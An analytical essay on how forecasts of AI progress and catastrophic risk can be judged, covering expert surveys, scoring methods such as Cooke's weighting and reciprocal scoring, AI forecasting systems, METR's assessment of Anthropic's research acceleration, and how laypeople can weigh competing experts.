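Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* quotes an official statement from March 2025 in which Anthropic also made a forecast. The company said it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Few LEAP experts would agree, since their median forecast is only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Anthropic's date is close enough that it will soon be clear which side was wrong, unless people disagree about what counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner.

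Some people other than company leaders have also expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews individual forecasts. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and none did. If the solution of September 2026 holds up, he was wrong by about nine months, whereas most of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were wrong by decades. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that AI would prove theorems as competently as he does by the end of 2025, and lost. Marcus, however, correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the tasks he and Miles Brundage had agreed on for a bet.

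### Have the specialists beaten the generalists?

On AI benchmarks, domain experts have a better record than superforecasters so far. In the XPT, they gave higher probabilities to all four surprises, and Todd also ranks them higher. The superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank 7 and electricity ranks 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half.

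It is less clear that technical knowledge gave the specialists their advantage. If it had, LEAP's computer scientists should make noticeably different forecasts from its economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, few of them statistically significant, so their accuracy should also be similar. The superforecasters also gave an earlier date than the specialists for eight-hour tasks, which counts against a general rule that specialists expect AI progress sooner.

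The climate results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it. They will then look perceptive when it advances quickly and naive when it doesn't. AI has advanced quickly since 2022, so a specialist with real insight and one who is habitually optimistic would have earned much the same scores, and nobody has yet been able to test whether AI specialists would notice a slowdown in time.

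Most of the settled questions also concern how well AI does on tests. A single company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, but changing how people work takes decisions by thousands of employers, and forecasts about that have turned out differently. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Those who expected slow AI progress may have been right for the wrong reason, if that was their only reason for expecting little economic change.

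Even for AI at work, where the forecast looks too low, panellists may have overestimated how fast use would grow. They predicted that about 4% of work would involve AI by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the survey had shown them a starting value of 2%, so those who answered 4% expected AI use to double. The researchers who produced the starting value later revised it to a range whose midpoint is 4.1%, so the panellists had underestimated how much people already used AI. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, use grew by 39% from about 4.1%.

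The two companies' revenue grew faster than the superforecasters expected, so economic forecasts haven't all erred in the same direction. But revenue is a poor guide to how much the companies' customers gain. The XPT's questions on labour-force participation in rich countries and on the share of American GDP from software and information services are due to resolve in 2030. The groups' forecasts on those questions will be a fairer test of the economists' caution than another mathematics benchmark would be.

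## How can forecasts be judged before their outcome is known?

Benchmark scores and company revenues resolve within a few years, but the central question about AI risk may not resolve this century. At the end of the 2023 project that brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Suppose one forecaster holds each view and no catastrophe happens. The worried forecaster had given that outcome 80% and the sceptic 99.88%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by

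0.9988 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.25 to 1.

In 2100, someone who had started out thinking the two figures equally likely to be right would become only slightly more confident in the sceptic's figure, giving it a 56% chance.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the worried forecaster by 0.20 ÷ 0.0012 ≈ 167 to 1, but there would probably be nobody left to score the forecasts.

Checking early hardly helps. If the worried forecaster spreads the 20% evenly over the years from 2026 to 2100, ten quiet years favour the sceptic by only about 1.03 to 1. Fourteen independent questions of this kind, all with quiet outcomes, would take the odds past 20 to 1, but a forecast about the whole century can be tested only once.

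Betting doesn't avoid the wait either, because a bettor's money is tied up until the question resolves. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a trader who is certain that nothing will happen should pay only about 5 cents today for a contract that pays a dollar in 2100 if nothing has happened, so the contract's price would reflect interest rates more than beliefs about AI.

Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to judge such forecasts, and each depends on an assumption that may fail for AI.

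### Short questions in place of long ones

The simplest method is to score people on questions that resolve soon and trust the best scorers on questions that resolve later. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. They cite the American intelligence agencies' tournament of 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who do substantially better than the baselines.

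Judging long-range forecasters by their record on short-range questions works only if skill at one carries over to the other. If the correlation between the two skills were 0.2, someone two standard deviations above average on short-range questions would be, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above average on long-range ones. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI, because the long-range questions haven't resolved. It may be low, because forecasting next year's AI test scores largely means extrapolating a trend, while a forecast for 2100 depends on things no trend yet covers, such as whether systems more capable than people would keep obeying them.

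Skill at forecasting short-term political questions may not even carry over to short-term questions about AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which several groups forecast benchmark scores. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. The superforecasters he recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and they still underestimated it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved.

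Even if skill did carry over, it might not settle the argument about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of the risks by 2100, so giving the accurate ones more weight would have favoured neither side. Sarma and colleagues call weighting long-run forecasts by track record an open problem.

### Cooke's method

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a more formal way to weight experts, which others have applied to dangers such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

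With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from that pattern by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be safe by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here are three invented experts:

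| Expert | Answers in the four intervals, from lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 51% |
| Emil | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 49% |
| Farid | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0.6% |

Farid gives the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 answers fall outside them when only about two should. Now suppose Dora gives some event a probability of 10%, Emil 20% and Farid 70%. A plain average is 33%. The weighted average is

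(0.97 × 10 + 0.93 × 20 + 0.012 × 70) ÷ 1.912 ≈ 15%.

The method is attractive for AI because test questions would measure some knowledge of the subject and some skill at forecasting, and, as Sarma and colleagues note, there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each.

The weights can be fragile, though. If one of Farid's misses at each end of his range had fallen just inside it, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his weight about 10%, sixteen times as large. A bigger difficulty is finding test questions that resemble the question of interest. An analyst could ask about the cost of an unannounced training run or a test score that a company hasn't published yet. Good answers would show that an expert knows the industry and the limits of that knowledge, but no question with a known answer would show insight into whether a superhuman system would act against its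 developers.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring works without a known answer. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. If the other team is careful, honest and looking at the same evidence, a forecaster's best guess at its median is their own conclusion from that evidence. This gives forecasters a financial reason to think hard about a question set in 2100, and the organisers can pay them without waiting until then.

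This method can discourage honest answers when a forecaster knows something the other team doesn't. Suppose a safety specialist has found a real flaw in the usual methods of controlling AI and believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other team to say 1%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the two answers, the specialist expects a penalty of (0.20 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.036 for answering honestly and none for answering 1%. The scheme therefore rewards the specialist for hiding the discovery. This matters for forecasts of AI risk because one of the main disputes there is whether specialists have knowledge that others lack.

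Peer prediction is a wider family of schemes that also use other people's answers, and some are designed to avoid penalizing people who know something most others don't. In one version, everyone gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. Answers that are more common than predicted score higher. Suppose 30% of a panel answer yes when asked whether some AI company has concealed a serious loss of control, but the panel's average prediction was 15%. "Yes" then scores ln(30 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.69, and "no" scores ln(70 ÷ 85) ≈ −0.19.

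The reasoning is that people who have seen evidence for "yes" will expect others to have seen it too, while people who haven't will underestimate how many have. A true answer with few supporters can therefore be more common than the panel expected. A rumour can be too, if it has spread through part of the panel without the rest noticing. The scheme rewards honesty under certain assumptions about how people form their beliefs, but an honest answer can still be wrong.

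Surveys on American presidential races from 1952 to 2008 asked the same people whom they intended to vote for and whom they expected to win their state. In 77 state races the two questions gave different answers, and the candidate people expected to win did so in 60 of them. People apparently drew on what they knew about their neighbours as well as on their own preferences. Predicting experts' opinions about AI is less obviously useful, because those opinions don't decide whether AI is dangerous in the way that votes decide an election.

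### How well experts predicted their own colleagues

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) included peer forecasts in a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. Participants estimated how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. They then predicted the median answer in their own expert group, and their pay depended partly on the accuracy of that prediction.

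| Group | People | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues' answers by 18 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. The AI experts may have thought they had special insight, or assumed that their peers were too conservative. Social pressure may keep people from saying in public that digital minds could come soon, which would make the opinion look rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and the participants may not have allowed for this when they guessed their colleagues'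 answers.

The accuracy of the philosophers and scientists may have been partly luck. Four of the five groups in the table predicted almost the same figure, between 30% and 33%, while the actual medians ran from 15% to 50%. Perhaps most people guessed about a third, and the philosophers happened to belong to a group whose median was close to that. The professional forecasters, who might have been expected to do well, missed by 15 points, though there were only seven of them.

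The second peer question was about how much of the public would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one. All four expert groups guessed too low, by 3.6 to 8.4 points, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

If peer forecasting measured insight, the better peer forecasters might hold different views from everyone else. Caviola and Saad tested about 50 correlations between peer accuracy and the other answers. Four were significant at the usual threshold, when two or three would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They noticed that better peer forecasters tended to expect the population of digital minds to grow faster. Peer accuracy correlated negatively with the predicted number of years until digital minds' total capacity for welfare matched that of a thousand humans (−0.18), a million (−0.29),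 a billion (−0.34) and a trillion (−0.37).

Caviola and Saad think this consistency may reflect something real. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who expects a billion soon will usually expect a trillion soon as well, so the four results largely repeat each other. They also give a good reason not to read much into peer accuracy here, which is that it may show only that a person guessed who else was taking the survey. One participant reasoned roughly this way, expecting high answers from the digital minds researchers because people who think digital minds are coming are more likely to study them.

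### A vote share reported as a probability

Forecasts of people's opinions are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, similar to those in its survey of economists. No public record could settle which description had come true, so the institute planned to let the panel decide. It asked members what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the closest match in December 2030.

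On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In November 2025 the institute reported these figures as the probability of each scenario. A reader on an online forum raised two objections. First, panellists would be choosing the scenario that matched most closely, so a world could count as "rapid" without most of that scenario's description being true. Second, the experts had forecast each scenario's share of the panellists' votes, which is different from its probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

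The share of votes a panellist expects an option to get can differ greatly from the probability she gives it of being the most popular choice. A panellist who answers 23% for rapid progress might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose it. She would then give it no chance of being the most popular, since the leader of three options needs at least a third of the votes. Or she might think there is a 69% chance that it narrowly leads with just over a third of the votes, and a 31% chance that nobody chooses it. Her expected share would still be about 23% (0.69 × 33.4%).

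(Some panellists probably ignored the wording and gave their own probability of the scenario. That would make the original report accidentally right about them, but nobody can tell from the answers who they were.)

The institute accepted both criticisms and changed the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The number is the same, but it no longer answers the question most readers had. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI was better in this respect, because respondents gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The question still used the panel's opinion as a proxy for whether AGI exists.

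### Conditional questions and early indicators

Conditional questions ask what a forecaster would believe if something else happened. Sarma and colleagues want more of them because an unconditional forecast is of little use to a government. A government told that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any particular policy would raise or lower it. They suggest asking how a forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

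Such questions also allow a limited check on the forecaster. Suppose someone says in 2026 that her estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 5% to 15% if an AI system completed a month-long software project unaided. If that happens and she stays at 5%, she owes an explanation, which others can ask for well before 2100. Moving to 15% would show that she is consistent, but not whether 15% is the right estimate.

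Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing multiweek software engineering projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They also list less dramatic indicators, such as productivity statistics, the cost of training runs and performance on tests relevant to national security. But they advise against treating any of these as a trip wire. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means once it has been reached. If AI automates half of AI research, for example, progress might speed up, or it might only keep its old pace as problems get harder.

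An indicator can show which of two forecasters is more accurate only if they make different predictions about it. Even one of the best indicators from the 2023 project was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters.

Conditional forecasts of policies have a further trap, which is that governments adopt policies for reasons. Suppose a treaty to slow AI would halve the risk of catastrophe whenever countries signed it, but they are much more likely to sign after a frightening accident:

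| | Chance of this situation | Chance of a treaty | Risk without a treaty | Risk with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A frightening accident happens | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| No such accident | 80% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Among the futures with a treaty, the risk of catastrophe is

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.01) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 7.8%.

Among those without one it is

(0.2 × 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 3.7%.

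An accurate forecaster would therefore say that catastrophe is twice as likely with a treaty as without one, even though the treaty halves the danger. A minister who took those two forecasts as advice would wrongly reject the treaty. Only one of the forecasts could ever be scored, because the treaty will either be adopted or not.

### Coherence checks

Some forecasts are faulty whatever happens, because they contradict each other. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it arrives by then and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance has to be

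0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%.

If the same person answers 3% to the plain question, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. In the surveys of AI researchers, for example, the median probability of extinction through loss of control was higher than the median for extinction from AI of any sort. That contradiction was between group medians, so each respondent's own answers may have been consistent.

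The check takes almost no effort and can be done before the outcome is known. But it doesn't identify which number is wrong, so the person above could make the two consistent by raising the 3% or lowering the 20%.

Passing a consistency check is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the digital minds survey, the median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, 73% that someone will ever create them, 65% that this happens by 2100 and 50% by 2050. Each event includes the next, so the probabilities should fall, and they do. But this consistency isn't evidence about whether a computer can have experiences. The forecaster who gives 20% to catastrophe and the one who gives 0.12% could both answer a hundred related questions without contradicting themselves.

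### What the 2026 review expects from expert surveys

In an April 2026 review of methods for forecasting AGI, Sarma and colleagues concluded that surveys of experts do some modest things well: they record the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of the technology, show how widely those beliefs vary, and, when repeated, show how experts respond to events. The surveys can't establish that the beliefs are accurate, mainly because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

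The review rates several kinds of evidence for robustness, meaning consistency and independence, not accuracy. It gives high ratings to trends in computing power, investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, and low ratings to the specific dates and to forecasts of economic effects. Planners therefore have more reason to take the shift seriously than to rely on any particular year.

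That is sensible advice, but the high rating for the movement of forecasts may be generous. It rests on surveys, prediction markets and computing models all having moved the same way. These three methods aren't independent, because they respond to the same published results and the people behind them read one another's work. The review itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

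The review also cites, as a reason for caution, Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Its general caution doesn't depend on that finding, and the error supports its recommendation that independent teams test influential forecasting work. According to the review, no independent team has systematically tested the models that use computing power to estimate when AGI will arrive. In those models, modest changes to an assumption about the brain can move the date by decades.

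Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about chips became a target that the industry organised itself to meet. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If a forecast of a 20% chance of catastrophe persuades governments to act and no catastrophe follows, that outcome will count slightly against the forecast, even though the forecast helped prevent the catastrophe.

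### AI systems as forecasters

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had matched or beaten top human forecasters on standard questions, which ask whether an event will happen by a date in the near future. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. Several copies of a language model search the news independently, and each produces a probability. Another copy looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to check the disputed facts. A final statistical step moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it, such as 60% when they should give 85%.

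The forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it did slightly worse than the market price. Averaging its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the market price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information the traders had missed. Alur and colleagues admit that some benchmark questions, such as those about chess players' ratings, have little to do with policy or the economy.

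These systems add cheap labour. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking one, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the probability at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

The agreement among the three forecasts is somewhat reassuring, but as Alexander says, the real check would be to wait until 2040. Until then, the forecasts support one another only by agreeing, which is what reciprocal scoring would reward, and forecasters who start from the same published evidence may share its mistakes. Shared mistakes are more likely among AI forecasters because they are usually built on one of a few leading language models.

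The low cost of querying an AI system makes some of the other substitutes more practical. An AI system can answer the same question in fifty wordings, with no memory of its earlier answers, so its coherence can be checked far more thoroughly than a human expert's. It could also work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions and so separate, for example, the effect of a treaty from the effect of the accident that led to it.

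We don't know whether it would do this well. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the conditional questions meant. People at the institute expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best humans. They are preparing a better test with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision causes. Real-world decisions can't be replayed this way, and skill at Freeciv may not carry over to treaties.

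Both AI forecasting systems and human superforecasters have been weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and by September it appeared to have solved one. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen. But forecasters usually start from the historical rate and adjust slightly, a method AI systems learned from humans, and this has now underestimated AI progress several years in a row.

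There are no results on how well AI systems forecast decades ahead. The ideal experiment would ask a model with no knowledge of events after, say, 1990 to forecast the following 25 years. Alur and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to keep later knowledge out even when testing forecasts of recent events, because it leaks in through training data and search tools. Even without such leaks, passing the test would show only that the model could forecast a 25-year period in which nobody built human-level AI.

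## How can an outsider decide whom to believe?

Most people who need an opinion on AI's risks can't check the technical claims and can't wait until 2100 to see which forecasters were right, so they have to choose between people who know more than they do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson can make that choice rationally. He assumed the layperson has no time to become an expert and no reliable opinions on the subject. Five kinds of evidence might still help: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

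### Watching experts argue

Goldman distinguishes between "esoteric" statements, which only people in the field can check, and "exoteric" ones, which anybody can. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. Laypeople usually can't tell how well the premises support the conclusion either, so they can rarely accept a conclusion on the strength of the argument itself.

The layperson can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the layperson can't judge the answers. Goldman warns against relying on speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

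This test partly helps an outsider judge a dispute from November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate what AI can do, because a computer can mark benchmark tasks right or wrong, while real research is messier. A reader can't audit his evidence, which comes from inside OpenAI and Google, but can check whether METR has an answer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR accepts that its measure covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Both sides therefore agree that the problem exists but disagree about how much it matters, which a layperson can't settle by following the debate.

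AI experts also seldom debate face to face. They publish separately, so an objection may go unanswered simply because the other side never read it.

### When agreement adds little

Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Hearing her endorse it favours the claim by 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 to 1. If a second expert, B, then agrees with the first, A, the odds are multiplied by

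P(B agrees, given that A endorsed it and it is true) ÷ P(B agrees, given that A endorsed it and it is false).

If B believes whatever A believes, the probability that B agrees with A is 1 whether A is right or wrong, so B's agreement doesn't change the odds. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. However many there are, they add nothing to the guru's credibility. B's agreement also adds nothing if B adopts A's opinions only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether A is right or wrong.

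Here is what five endorsements are worth to a person who starts out thinking the claim as likely to be true as false:

| How the other four reached their view | Combined odds | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They copied the first expert | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| They checked her reasons, and would agree 90% of the time if she was right and 60% if she was wrong | 10 to 1 | 91% |
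| They worked from separate evidence, as reliably as she did | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The middle row is the usual case, because experts usually read one another. Goldman points out that one expert's agreement with another is still some evidence if the first would sometimes have caught the second's mistake. A small group can also outweigh a large one. If each independent opinion counts for 2 to 1, three experts with separate evidence would favour a claim by 8 to 1, while ten opponents who all copied one person would count against it by only 2 to 1.

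In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted three prominent people who were alarmed about the near future. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project; Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board; and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is married to Christiano.

Their three warnings aren't independent evidence. Kokotajlo's group had just changed its forecast to 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) describes Christiano's new predictions as another reaction to the report.

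The AI Futures Project tried several methods of extrapolation of its own, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But one started from METR's estimate, another from the productivity gains that staff reported, and a third from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated. If data from inside Anthropic are misleading, several of these methods will be wrong together. The sceptics' case has a similar weakness, since much of it rests on data that OpenAI chose to publish.

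### Credentials and official panels

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Examiners award a doctorate when a student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic, so the doctorate is worth only as much as those methods. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found reason to doubt the expertise of mental health professionals even though their profession takes credentials very seriously.

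On the probability of human extinction, credentials hardly help an outsider to choose, because equally qualified AI researchers give very different estimates.

Governments also select experts on the public's behalf, using different rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which draws on more than 100 experts. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of its advisory panel. The United Nations General Assembly set up a 40-person scientific panel in August 2025. The resolution calls for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

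The European Union's AI Act, which created a panel to advise on enforcing the law, emphasizes scientific and technical expertise more than the UN resolution does. It also has a stricter rule on conflicts of interest, requiring members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems and to publish a declaration of their interests. The UN resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but doesn't bar people who work for AI companies. The European rule protects the panel from the industry's influence, but it also keeps out the people who have seen unreleased systems.

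None of the three bodies requires its members to have a record of accurate forecasting. That is reasonable for panels that mostly review existing evidence. But when such a panel says what is likely to happen in ten years, membership is not evidence of skill at forecasting.

### What company insiders know and what they gain

According to Goldman, an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to find out. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Researchers could have produced that gap without lying, by settling doubtful points in their sponsor's favour.

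It is harder to tell how an AI company's interests might bias its claims. Claims of rapid progress attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was examining it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Warnings of danger can make a product sound powerful, and regulation may hurt smaller rivals more than the company that asked for it. But the same warnings may frighten customers or lead to rules that hold the company back. Safety organisations have interests too, because their funding depends partly on people believing in the danger. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence in this way, and that laypeople find such bias especially hard to detect.

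Insiders know things that outsiders don't. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access to interviews, training data and results from unreleased models. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, it estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models mattered because, as thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with the model Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

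Well-informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

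Anthropic may even have been too cautious in public. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a post on Brinsa's company website, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. If that is accurate, it is evidence against the view that companies always exaggerate.

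Insiders' impressions of their own work are a poor guide to how much AI speeds it up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them. Staff had earlier reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Greenblatt put the true figure at around 1.6. Todd also doubted the fourfold figure, because METR had previously found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

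Even an honest and accurate answer of 12 wouldn't mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments that AI can't hurry. The project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8.

Other insiders, at OpenAI, found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure, in an analysis published a few days after METR's report. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's data as richer. OpenAI also gains when investors expect rapid progress, so financial interest alone can't explain why the two companies' results differ.

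Outsiders can't easily check METR's work, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but thought them the right choice. Releasing methods for faster AI development could be dangerous, but the same explanation would also suit a company with something to hide, and a reader can't tell which is the case.

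A reader who can't see the evidence has to decide how far to trust METR, so Goldman's questions about interests also apply to it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's new rules would require that person to withdraw from the work. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It can examine Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it to.

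In his post on the updated forecasts, thezvi asks why anyone needed METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace. One reason, suggested by the cancer drug study, is that the same conclusion is more credible from someone with less to gain from it. METR's confirmation therefore adds some credibility, though it would add more if others could examine the data. Cotra, though alarmed, said the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

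### Yudkowsky's track record

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is one. A person who keeps getting such statements right, when guessing would almost always fail, must know something that others don't. The layperson can then put some trust in the people this expert has trained or recommends.

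Outsiders can sometimes rely on experts to check a claim about AI. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians can check the proof once they have it, and outsiders can learn their verdict. But no one has a record of successfully predicting the effects of superhuman machines, so an outsider has to judge people on their other predictions.

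In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who works on AI risk, reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky's past predictions about technology. Many people gave great weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk because he had developed many of the original arguments and had probably thought about them for longer than anyone else. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers.

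Critics objected to Garfinkel's method. He had described his examples as cherry-picked, and someone with six failed predictions could have made ten predictions or a hundred. One critic, also an AI safety researcher, called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and argued that most people with cleaner records had never risked a big claim. Counting visible mistakes would therefore reward people who say little or repeat a cautious consensus.

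That is a good objection to Garfinkel's comparison but a weaker defence of Yudkowsky's numbers, because a person can have original and important ideas and still be far too confident in them. Several of the critics agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. One thought he had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but still advised readers to take from him the belief that "we're probably doomed" rather than a 99% probability of doom.

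Garfinkel replied with a long list of things he would have done differently. He said he should have explained at the start that his examples were the first that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He admitted that he hadn't shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against his contributions, and that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it. He would also have qualified or removed an example about Yudkowsky's more mathematical arguments, because commenters had pointed out a more charitable reading.

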